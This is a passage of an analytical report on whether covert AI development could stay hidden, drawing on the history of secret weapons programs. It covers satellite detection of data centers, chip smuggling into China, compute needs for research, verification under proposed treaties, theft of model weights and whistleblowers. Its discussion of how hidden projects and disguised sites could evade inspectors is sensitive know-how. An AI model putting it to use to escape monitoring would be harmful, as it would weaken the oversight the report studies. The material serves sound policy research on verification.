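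Grimes counted the National Security Agency's entire staff, though he thought far fewer people knew about PRISM. His lowest p is therefore a rate per employee, and a rate per person who knew would be higher. Applying the per-employee rate to a weapons program requires counting all of the program's employees too, and assumes that about the same share of them knew the secret as at the agency.

Three scandals are also a poor guide to weapons programs, because the people who exposed them were protesting what they saw as wrongdoing. Someone building a stealth aircraft may be proud of the work, and a weapons worker in Saddam Hussein's Iraq risked execution for leaking. Leaks are not independent either, because a political collapse or a first defection can prompt more leaks.

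The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, so the risk from satellites, intercepted messages, trade records and inspectors comes on top of the risk it calculates. It doesn't account for who learns the secret. At least four people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union. Even if the Manhattan Project had employed its peak workforce for all three years, those four would amount to about 11 spies per million person-years, more than twice Grimes's lowest rate. Yet the project stayed hidden from Germany and from most Americans until it was over.

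The formula is useful for showing that a secret shared by many people for many years is hard to keep, but it cannot predict whether a particular program will stay hidden for five years or fifteen.

### The programs missing from the table

Every program in the table came to light. Any that are still completely secret can't be included, so the median of 10 years may be too low. Grimes's estimate of p has the same problem, because he could only use conspiracies that had failed. He concedes that this may make p too high, but thinks his high estimates of how many people were involved more than offset this.

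Programs that governments announced themselves have a related problem, because the time they stayed secret is only a minimum for how long they could have stayed hidden. South Africa's bombs went unconfirmed for 19 years, until the government chose to disclose them. Statisticians call such data censored, like the results of a medical study that ends while some patients are still alive. The military side of the Soviet biological program has stayed hidden for more than half a century so far, so its figure is also a minimum.

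Biological weapons programs are probably more likely than nuclear arsenals to remain hidden today. A nuclear arsenal deters only if others know or suspect that it exists, so a state that builds one has a reason to reveal it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* counts ten states widely thought to have acquired nuclear weapons, and only two of them, Israel and South Africa, were slow to announce it. States have much less reason to reveal biological weapons, which are illegal and of doubtful use as a deterrent.

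The table also omits programs that outsiders caught early. Sokolski reports that Washington pressed Taiwan to stop its nuclear work at the first signs of it, and acted almost as fast against South Korea. Including more such cases would lower the median. There is no good way to tell which of the two biases is larger, so 10 years is best read as typical of large programs that survived their early years and were later exposed.

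### What secrecy costs

Secrecy usually makes a program slower and more expensive, though nobody seems to have measured how much it generally does so. Peter Westwick estimates that security added 15 percent to the cost of the B-2 bomber, one of the few figures available. His estimate could hardly include the ideas that were lost because secrecy kept the right people from meeting.

Joseph and Poznansky (2024) point out in *Secret Innovation* that most research finds open organizations more innovative, because colleagues compete, collaborate and share ideas. An agency that wants to keep secrets from foreigners has to restrict what its own staff tell each other, and so loses some of that innovation. Robert Oppenheimer refused to impose such restrictions at Los Alamos, where the Soviet Union had its best-known spies.

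Secrecy can help at the very beginning, however. In Joseph and Poznansky's mathematical model, a researcher has a risky idea that a manager would reject for fear of being blamed. Secrecy lets the researcher run a first test without asking and come back with evidence that the idea works, though this puts a greater burden on the researcher. The manager may prefer not to look too closely, and can plead ignorance if the test goes wrong. The model predicts that secrecy produces more breakthroughs and more disgraces. The two political scientists illustrate the first with CORONA, the first American spy satellite program, and the second with MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to master mind control. Two chosen cases cannot show which outcome is more common. The advantage also fades as a project grows, when even secretive agencies tend to share information more widely to improve it.

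Hiding from inspectors and exporters hampers a program more than hiding from the press, because it limits what the program can buy and build. Iraq chose calutrons partly because export controls did not cover the main equipment, but after years of work the calutrons had produced almost nothing useful. Secret suppliers are also unreliable. Libya's conversion plant arrived without instructions, and Libya could hardly complain in public about a secret purchase. Montgomery, quoted by Koch, rates the parts that countries get through clandestine nuclear assistance below what a used-car salesman sells, and argues that foreign help is often counterproductive.

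Secrecy inside a program can also hide failure from its leaders, because few people can check the work. This may have happened with Iraq's calutrons.

Secret work can still be fast. According to the Wilson Center, every other country has taken longer to develop nuclear weapons than the Manhattan Project did. The project had enormous resources and most of the world's best nuclear physicists, and it could buy what it needed at home without explaining its orders to a foreign government.

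## What physical traces an AI project leaves

Anyone building the most capable AI today depends on a few suppliers in several countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce an AI treaty, argues that this concentration makes it feasible to follow every new AI chip from the factory to the building where it will run.

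Large numbers of chips also use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. A big AI data center therefore needs a high-capacity power connection, backup generators and cooling equipment, much of it outdoors.

### From chips to megawatts

Researchers often measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the output of one Nvidia H100 chip. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so servers with 100,000 chips draw roughly 130 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research group studies data centers, adds 14 percent for other computing equipment. This brings the site's *IT power*, the electricity its computers use, to about 145 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 40 percent at peak, for a total of about 175 to 205 megawatts.

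The next table compares this example with Epoch AI's estimates for three of the largest sites operating in late 2026.

| Site | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example with 100,000 H100s | 145 | 100,000 | 1.5 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.3 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.9 |
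| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.8 |

A site with 100,000 H100s would use about a seventh as much power as New Carlisle. Colossus 2 has 11 times the computing power of the H100 site but uses less than seven times the electricity, because its chips are newer. As chips improve, the same amount of computing leaves a smaller physical footprint. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since 2024, while the record for computing power has doubled every seven months.

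### How outsiders measure a data center

Epoch AI learns of most sites from news reports, company announcements and its own earlier research, then studies them in commercial satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

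Cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American sites normally need an air-quality permit, and local governments often publish the applications. The applications can include the number and capacity of the generators and sometimes the building plans.

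The researchers estimate a site's power by counting the cooling units and using the number and size of the fans to calculate how much heat each unit can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The figure in a permit was almost exactly the same.

Other estimates are less certain. In principle, the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, though Epoch AI thinks any one estimate of IT power has an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors could be larger at unfamiliar kinds of site, because Epoch AI has known the true cooling capacity in only two cases and adjusted the model to fit its other comparison figures. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got an unrealistic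 estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the computing power it could not place is probably not secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States, and misses many data centers under 100 megawatts. Even at the sites it has found, Epoch AI often does not know who uses the computers, because AI companies rent them under private agreements.

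### Huawei's site at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of the working capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers, which the chipmaker Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put it at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

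The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The northern zone has few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that its buildings probably did not hold powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, they found four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. One image showed water vapor above a cooling tower, and others showed colored smears around the fans, which meant the fans were turning. These and other signs indicated that three of the four buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a timeline of the site, puts those three at 170 megawatts after allowing for a report that only about 76 percent of the area's server racks were in use.

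Satellite images could not show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the types from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips went into use four months after Huawei sold them. This method probably accounts for part of the wide range. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, more than twice as much as Colossus 2. A state without access to the best chips would have to hide a larger site for the same computing power.

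But Huawei was not hiding Horinger. Construction began after an official ceremony in October 2023, and a local government announcement helped date the fourth building. The study is good evidence that outsiders can estimate the size of a known site, but weak evidence that they could find a secret one.

### How small a site can outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how well outsiders could detect sites of four sizes, assuming at first that nobody was trying to disguise them.

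| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What shows from outside | Detection without disguise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large cooling plant | Reliable by satellite |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size | Mostly possible, chiefly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
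| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | Not feasible from appearance |

Electricity records are also less useful for identifying smaller data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Even a steady load of 10 megawatts could belong to a cryptocurrency mine or a chemical plant.

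The threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests mainly on one test of a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to establish a firm limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Finding a data center also does not prove that it is for AI. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data center is for AI. The uneven cooling at Horinger suggests that the images can sometimes help, at least when the chips are packed densely. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining images with inspections and suppliers' records, since data centers need many specialized components besides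 chips.

If the owner tries to hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten no longer rule out undetected facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They say this part of their analysis is very uncertain. The possibility is worth taking seriously because modest disguises helped Syria's reactor and Iraq's Tarmiya plant go unrecognized in satellite images.

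Counting chips sets a rough upper limit on what could be hidden. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would identify the owners of many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. That limit is still very high, since a million H100s would nearly match Colossus 2. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is.

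### Smuggled chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. It discounts that figure for allegations that might be false, then scales it up on the assumption that 10 to 80 percent of such smuggling becomes public, with a median of 25 percent. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amounts they seem to sell. The medians were about 530,000 H100-equivalents for the first method and 700,000 for the second.

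Both methods depend heavily on guesses. The assumed detection rate draws on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling. Nearly 90 percent of the alleged total comes from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centers seem to hold far fewer chips than it imported. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

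Trade statistics give some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the difference, although two countries' customs records can disagree for innocent reasons.

In September 2026 C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported on the trade using Chinese government records and Southeast Asian customs data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. It also identified 50 shipments that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. These were worth about $13.4 million, or about half a percent of the value in the Supermicro case.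 C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and thinks its figures almost certainly understate the trade, so its findings are better evidence of the routes than of the amount.

Chip smuggling resembles the way Pakistan, Iran and Libya bought centrifuge parts. Smugglers rely on middlemen, front companies and transit countries, as A. Q. Khan relied on Dubai. CNAS (2023), a Washington research group, made the comparison when it predicted that chip smuggling would grow, noting that Iran and North Korea had smuggled goods with civilian uses for their nuclear programs.

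Smuggled chips are easier to use than smuggled centrifuge parts. Libya received thousands of centrifuge casings without the rotors they needed to work, while a buyer of AI servers gets a finished product. Chip dealers in China can also advertise, because selling the chips is legal there. In 2024, *Wall Street Journal* reporters found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces.

Investigators can recognize a chip far more easily than a centrifuge part. Malaysian nuclear experts could not say for certain what Khan's aluminum parts were for, whereas an Nvidia chip has one known designer, which tracks large orders. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. About 50,000 chips are therefore unaccounted for, like the 17 tonnes of growth medium in Iraq, and neither gap shows where the goods went.

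Smugglers have to hide a purchase from American officials, but the buyer may then run the chips openly in an ordinary data center. Many orders are also small; one dealer told *The New York Times* that companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time. At a single site, 660,000 H100-equivalents would need more than 500 megawatts, even if the hardware were as efficient as Colossus 2's. The evidence of smuggling shows that a project could acquire many chips without American officials knowing, but not that it could run them together unnoticed.

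### How much computing research needs

Researchers can develop many new ideas for AI on very few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements in training methods behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the hardware used in the papers that introduced them. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used a machine with less than a tenth the speed of one H100.

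Barnett could count only published successes, so these figures leave out failed experiments and the leading companies' secret methods. The amount of hardware used to develop new ideas has also roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

A more fundamental objection is that an idea that works in a small test may not be the one that matters in a large model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The important innovations it tested on small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding other researchers' results still left the total below a hundredfold.

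The paper attributes most of the difference to improvements that help more as models grow. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the older design it replaced at a modest performance target, and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2017's models gives an advantage of about 77 times. A team with only a few chips could therefore badly underestimate how much its best idea would help at a larger scale.

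However, Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern using models of at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They tested several sizes and extrapolated from the results. A secret laboratory could do the same, but such trends can mislead. In 2020 an influential study of how to divide computing between larger models and more training data got the balance wrong, partly because its experiments were too small.

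*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason to be cautious about the objection. Researchers may have favored ideas that pay off at large scale because their computing budgets kept growing, and with a fixed budget they might find more ideas that work in small training runs. This is plausible, but nobody has seen a leading laboratory work under such a limit for long.

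Even a full training run may need less hardware than outsiders assume. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, 10,000 H100s could perform that many in about five months. A site of that size is near the limit of what satellites can reliably find. But a leading developer needs computing beyond the final run, for experiments, failed attempts and customers.

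### Enrichment plant or laboratory?

Large AI data centers resemble uranium enrichment plants in that they need specialized equipment from a few suppliers, and their power and cooling are hard to hide. Inspectors could also compare the number of chips delivered with the number installed, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium.

Early AI research resembles work in a dual-use biological laboratory. It can take place in an ordinary building with equipment that has many legitimate uses, so an outsider would need to know what people were doing inside to recognize it. Testing an idea at scale leaves more of a trace because it may need hundreds or thousands of chips, but outsiders could easily miss that many.

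Like a vaccine plant, a large data center can also serve more than one purpose, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Its electricity use can set an upper bound on how much computing took place, but it cannot show how capable the resulting model is, just as satellites could not show how badly Iraq's calutrons were working.

The comparison with enrichment is also likely to weaken over time. Enriching enough uranium for a particular bomb design always takes about the same amount of work, but the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Barnett cites an estimate that it falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a task that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 1,100 in two years, a size that satellites would usually miss. The decline may be slower for small projects, if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale.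 Still, inspectors who look only for sites as large as today's could repeat the mistake analysts made in Iraq, when they looked for centrifuges and dismissed calutrons.

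## How long an AI lead could be kept secret

A leading AI company can hide how good its best model is, though it cannot easily hide that it is building better ones. The stealth aircraft program suggests that such a secret can last, because the F-117's shape stayed hidden until 1988 even though the trade press had reported the program in 1976.

AI companies already have models whose capabilities outsiders cannot measure. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in April that nobody outside could try Mythos, a new Anthropic model that had drawn attention from cybersecurity specialists. China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its protections against misuse improved. The public therefore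 knows that Anthropic is withholding models but cannot test them.

Companies also publish less than they used to. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, OpenAI described the design, training method and data of its GPT-3 model in detail in 2020, and Google published similarly detailed research on training in 2022. Outsiders now have to estimate much of this, and they make mistakes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Anyone who relied on those estimates would have underrated Anthropic's methods, which achieved the same results with less computing.

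Watching data centers does not solve this problem, because a satellite image cannot show how much of the computing power goes to AI research or how well the research is going. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that by some estimates the leading companies spend about half their computing power on AI research.

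### The argument from short timescales

Outsiders took a median of about three years to suspect a large covert weapons program and about ten to understand it. A developer might get the benefit of an AI lead within months, and Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programs were. If all this is right, a developer could finish using its lead before anyone else knew it had one.

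The historical figures apply only loosely to AI. Outsiders took three years to suspect weapons programs they had never heard of, but everyone already suspects the leading AI companies of trying to get ahead. A company hiding a lead would therefore have only the time between suspicion and certainty, though this was the longer of the two periods in most of the past cases. But some of those programs stayed poorly understood partly because they were achieving little, as Libya's was, and a developer with a real lead would have more for outsiders to discover.

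The claim that months would be enough depends on forecasts. In one scenario from the AI Futures Project, companies racing with little regulation have AI that can do a programmer's job by early 2030 and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human expert, about a year later. Nobody has seen progress that fast. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, puts the American lead over China at perhaps eight months and doubts that this would bring dominance. If a lead takes several years to bring dominance, the developer has to keep it secret for that long.

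Scher's judgment holds better for early research than for testing ideas at scale, and Scher is uncertain overall about how easily governments could verify a ban on research. The paper does not estimate how long a secret project would last.

The larger problem is that the argument combines the advantages of two different projects. A well-known company might need only a year because it has enormous data centers, but it cannot hide its existence. A hidden project would have far fewer chips, so it would need much longer.

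### How far a hidden project could get

The most detailed estimates for a hidden project come from *AI 2040*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends a course of action called Plan A and describes what might follow. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to declare their AI chips, open their data centers to each other's inspectors and slow AI development. Five of the scenario's six authors estimated the chance of such a deal, with answers ranging from 3 to 15 percent.

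In the scenario, companies first declare large purchases, and within a year every owner of more than about 2,800 H100-equivalents has accounted for its chips. Investigators cannot trace about 1 percent of the computing power sold, partly because smugglers kept no record of their customers. They later find half of the missing computing power in satellite images. Both governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

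Brendan Halstead led the work on covert projects. A reader quotes the main estimate in the comments on *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a follow-up post by the AI Futures Project. Other figures come from a reply on the project's behalf under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, and from *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario.

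| Question | Estimate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much of the world's AI computing power could China divert? | 0.1 to 1.4 percent (80 percent interval) | Supplement quoted under AI Futures Project's post |
| How large would the hidden project be? | Median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for detection | The same comments |
| How does that compare with the leading companies before the deal? | About 30 times less computing power | Reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* |
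| Would it reach AI better than top human experts, undetected, before 2040? | About a 10 percent chance | The same reply |
| Would the deal collapse or badly weaken by then? | About a 50 percent chance | The same reply |
| How long would a hidden project need for a decisive advantage? | More than a decade, with 1.5 percent of chips hidden | Astral Codex Ten |

The first estimate is the share China could divert "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation," as the supplement puts it, so American officials might still have strong suspicions. In the terms used for the weapons programs, the estimate concerns confident assessment and is of little use for judging when suspicion would first arise. It also assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments do their part competently.

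A project with a small share of the world's chips could still be very large. Hamamoto reports that 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001 percent of the world total, which implies a total of about 280 million in the scenario. The range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent is therefore 280,000 to almost 4 million H100-equivalents. The median project would have more computing power than the Colossus 2 data center.

That is still little computing power by the scenario's standards, and the forecasters think it would slow the project badly. They estimate that having a tenth of the computing power for research makes the final stretch of AI progress about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship continues at lower levels, having a thirtieth would make it about 14 times slower (10^0.78 is about 6, and 30^0.78 is about 14). Progress that takes a leading company one year would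 then take the project about 14 years, or 6 to 22 years using the ends of the interval. This agrees with Alexander's "more than a decade," but it is not independent support, because the inputs come from the same forecasters.

Stolen or leaked work would shorten that time. The AI Futures Project lists as open questions whether companies can prevent the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how much a hidden project could gain by distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

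Scher also expects slow progress because a ban on dangerous AI research would reduce the effort going into it. The paper builds on the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would impose such a ban. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. That guess covers the whole field, though, and a government running a secret project could protect its researchers from prosecution.

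### What critics say about these estimates

Plan A is meant to work without either side having to trust the other. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that both would still have to trust the initial declarations of chips, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. The initial declarations are the most worrying of the three, since a government that plans to cheat would hide its chips before anyone starts counting. Iraq's first declarations in 1991 were false, and inspectors spent years correcting them. Friedman also notes that, by the project's own account, many of the necessary systems do not exist yet.

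Chip smuggling provides a rough test of how well anyone could count hidden chips. American investigators knew that chips were being smuggled but not how many, and Epoch AI's high estimate of the total is more than five times its low estimate. This test somewhat understates how well chips could be counted under Plan A, because China would have agreed to inspections.

Officials may not be persuaded even by good evidence. An essay published by Algorism, a website that promotes standards of conduct, argues that officials would have to decide whether a discrepancy in the chip count was an accounting error or a sign of a secret project, and might explain it away. The CIA did something similar when it learned of A. Q. Khan's sale to Iran. Officials could also conclude that a secret project exists when it doesn't, as they did over Iraq in 2002.

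Detection could also come too late. Under Plan A, either country could destroy the other's main data centers if it caught the other cheating. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that if detection took several days, a very fast burst of AI progress might already be over. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect missiles in flight. An AI takeoff would have no such signal, and governments might have to wait for experts to agree that one was happening.

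Forethought's objection applies mainly to a government that openly breaks the deal using its large data centers. A hidden project with a thirtieth of the computing power would be much slower, unless someone found a far more efficient way to build AI. Commenters on the announcement of *AI 2040* argue about how likely that is. If such a method existed and both governments knew of it, each could secretly run very capable AI on modest hardware. Alexander accepts a version of this point, writing that deals of this kind become impossible once a university's computers can train dangerous AI.

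### Why a company's lead might not stay secret

A known company with a secret model does not have to hide any chips, but its staff can take what they know to rivals. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance frontier AI, and notes that the secrets behind better algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge. A researcher who changes jobs can remember which approach worked without taking any documents. The makers of stealth aircraft had better protection, because a rival who understood the idea still had to learn how to manufacture the surfaces.

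South Africa could hide its bombs partly because American intelligence gave the country a low priority. No leading AI company can count on so little attention, because competitors, journalists and several governments follow the field. But even close attention can lead to wrong conclusions. Iraq was under intense scrutiny in 2002, and most American agencies were still wrong about its weapons programs.

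Theft may be the most serious limit on secrecy. Lohn says China had little reason to steal AI until recently but has more now because the best models give an advantage in cyber operations. AI companies also hold a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws that would be valuable to a thief. A thief could take the weights, the algorithms or the practical know-how needed for training.

Security at AI companies falls short of what keeping a lead secret would require. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes major gaps in computer and physical security at the leading laboratories, and calls insiders a big problem. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the report concludes that neither the laboratories nor existing data centers could stop a capable state from stealing model weights. Scher also doubts that corporate security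 would withstand a well-resourced government.

*America's Superintelligence Project* treats staff who are Chinese nationals or have family or money in China as a particular security concern. Such ties can be used to pressure staff, but screening for them would miss many spies. Three of the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos were born in the United States.

If thieves copy a model's weights and have enough chips to run it, they learn how capable the model is and remove much of the lead. They have no reason to tell anyone else, so the lead could end without the public, and perhaps the company, knowing. Similarly, Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project while most Americans did not know the project existed.

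Using a lead can also reveal it. Lohn mentions XBow, a company whose AI found more software flaws than any human competitor on a public leaderboard in 2025. The ranking advertised the system by showing everyone what it could do. A company that wants income from its best model eventually has to let customers use it.

But the use that matters most for a growing lead, building the next model with the company's best current one, is also the hardest to see. Outsiders have little data on how far AI has automated this research. The first visible sign might be a product much better than anyone expected. Scher suggests having outsiders test models for unexplained jumps in ability, but they can only test models they have access to.

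In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a rule that would make a short secret lead less useful. One version would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. To enforce it, someone inside the company would have to know when training had finished and which models the researchers were using.

### Fewer people who could talk

Insiders supplied the decisive evidence on many past programs, so automation could remove an important source of evidence. Scher writes that once AI can do most research, a secret project needs chips but hardly any human experts. By the leak formula discussed earlier, a secret shared by 200 people would have a 0.1 to 5 percent chance of leaking within a year.

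Few employees of the Soviet biological program officially knew what the work was for, but in a largely automated laboratory, nearly all of those 200 people would know how capable the AI was. Each of these 200 would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important because it will flood other channels with noise and disinformation. It also warns that AI could help security services predict where foreign officers will meet their agents, which would make human sources harder to run.

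Automation leaves other traces, because companies can keep records of what their AI systems do. Scher expects fewer legal and moral objections to closely monitoring an AI system than to closely monitoring an employee. Inspectors could search these records for forbidden research under a treaty, but without a treaty the records belong to the company that wants to keep the secret.

### What is known about whistleblowers

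Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find covert AI projects. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what makes people come forward, using 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. They recorded 58 fields of data for each case from interviews, news reports and academic work.

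| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
| --- | --- |
| Worked for the organization they reported | At least 90% |
| Had an apparently moral motive | At least 87% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Were partly motivated by money | 27% |
| Reported anonymously | 13% |
| Received death threats | 13% |

Whistleblowers have good reason to say their motives were noble, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and left a field blank when they were unsure. Moral motives also ranked first in an earlier study of drug-industry whistleblowers, who stood to receive 15 to 25 percent of any money recovered.

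The sample contains only people whose reports succeeded, so it cannot show what separates them from colleagues who stayed silent or whom nobody believed. Famous cases are overrepresented, which probably explains why so few of these people were anonymous. Almost three-quarters of the cases are American, and a worker in a secret Chinese government project would face very different risks.

An AI lead of eight months could be over before a typical whistleblower's complaint had any effect. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but half of them first went to someone inside the organization, and many had to try more than once. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of about three years.

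Most of the whistleblowers reported wrongdoing such as fraud or safety violations, but a company that keeps its best model secret may not be breaking any law. To come forward, its employees would have to believe that the secrecy itself was dangerous. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of any resulting penalty, as American financial regulators do, but that works only if the company has broken a rule and is penalized for it. For people in foreign projects, Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

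A whistleblower would also need proof. One commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* suggests this could be research produced by the model, logs of it working on its own, or a large body of internal correspondence. Mordechai Vanunu had photographs from Dimona, but Hussein Kamel had no proof for his claim that Iraq's weapons were gone.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders can now see unreleased models without a leak. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

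The following month, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Scher proposes a stronger version for a treaty, with full-time auditors from an international body inside the most important companies. The proposal is modeled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Those inspectors work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are there because the companies invited them, much as American visitors saw Dimona on Israel's terms.

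Even so, they make it harder for either company to hide a large jump in capability from everyone outside. Whether the public would hear about it in time depends on what the companies redact and how long any delay lasts. A two-month delay would matter little for a ten-year program, but it would cover a quarter of an eight-month lead.
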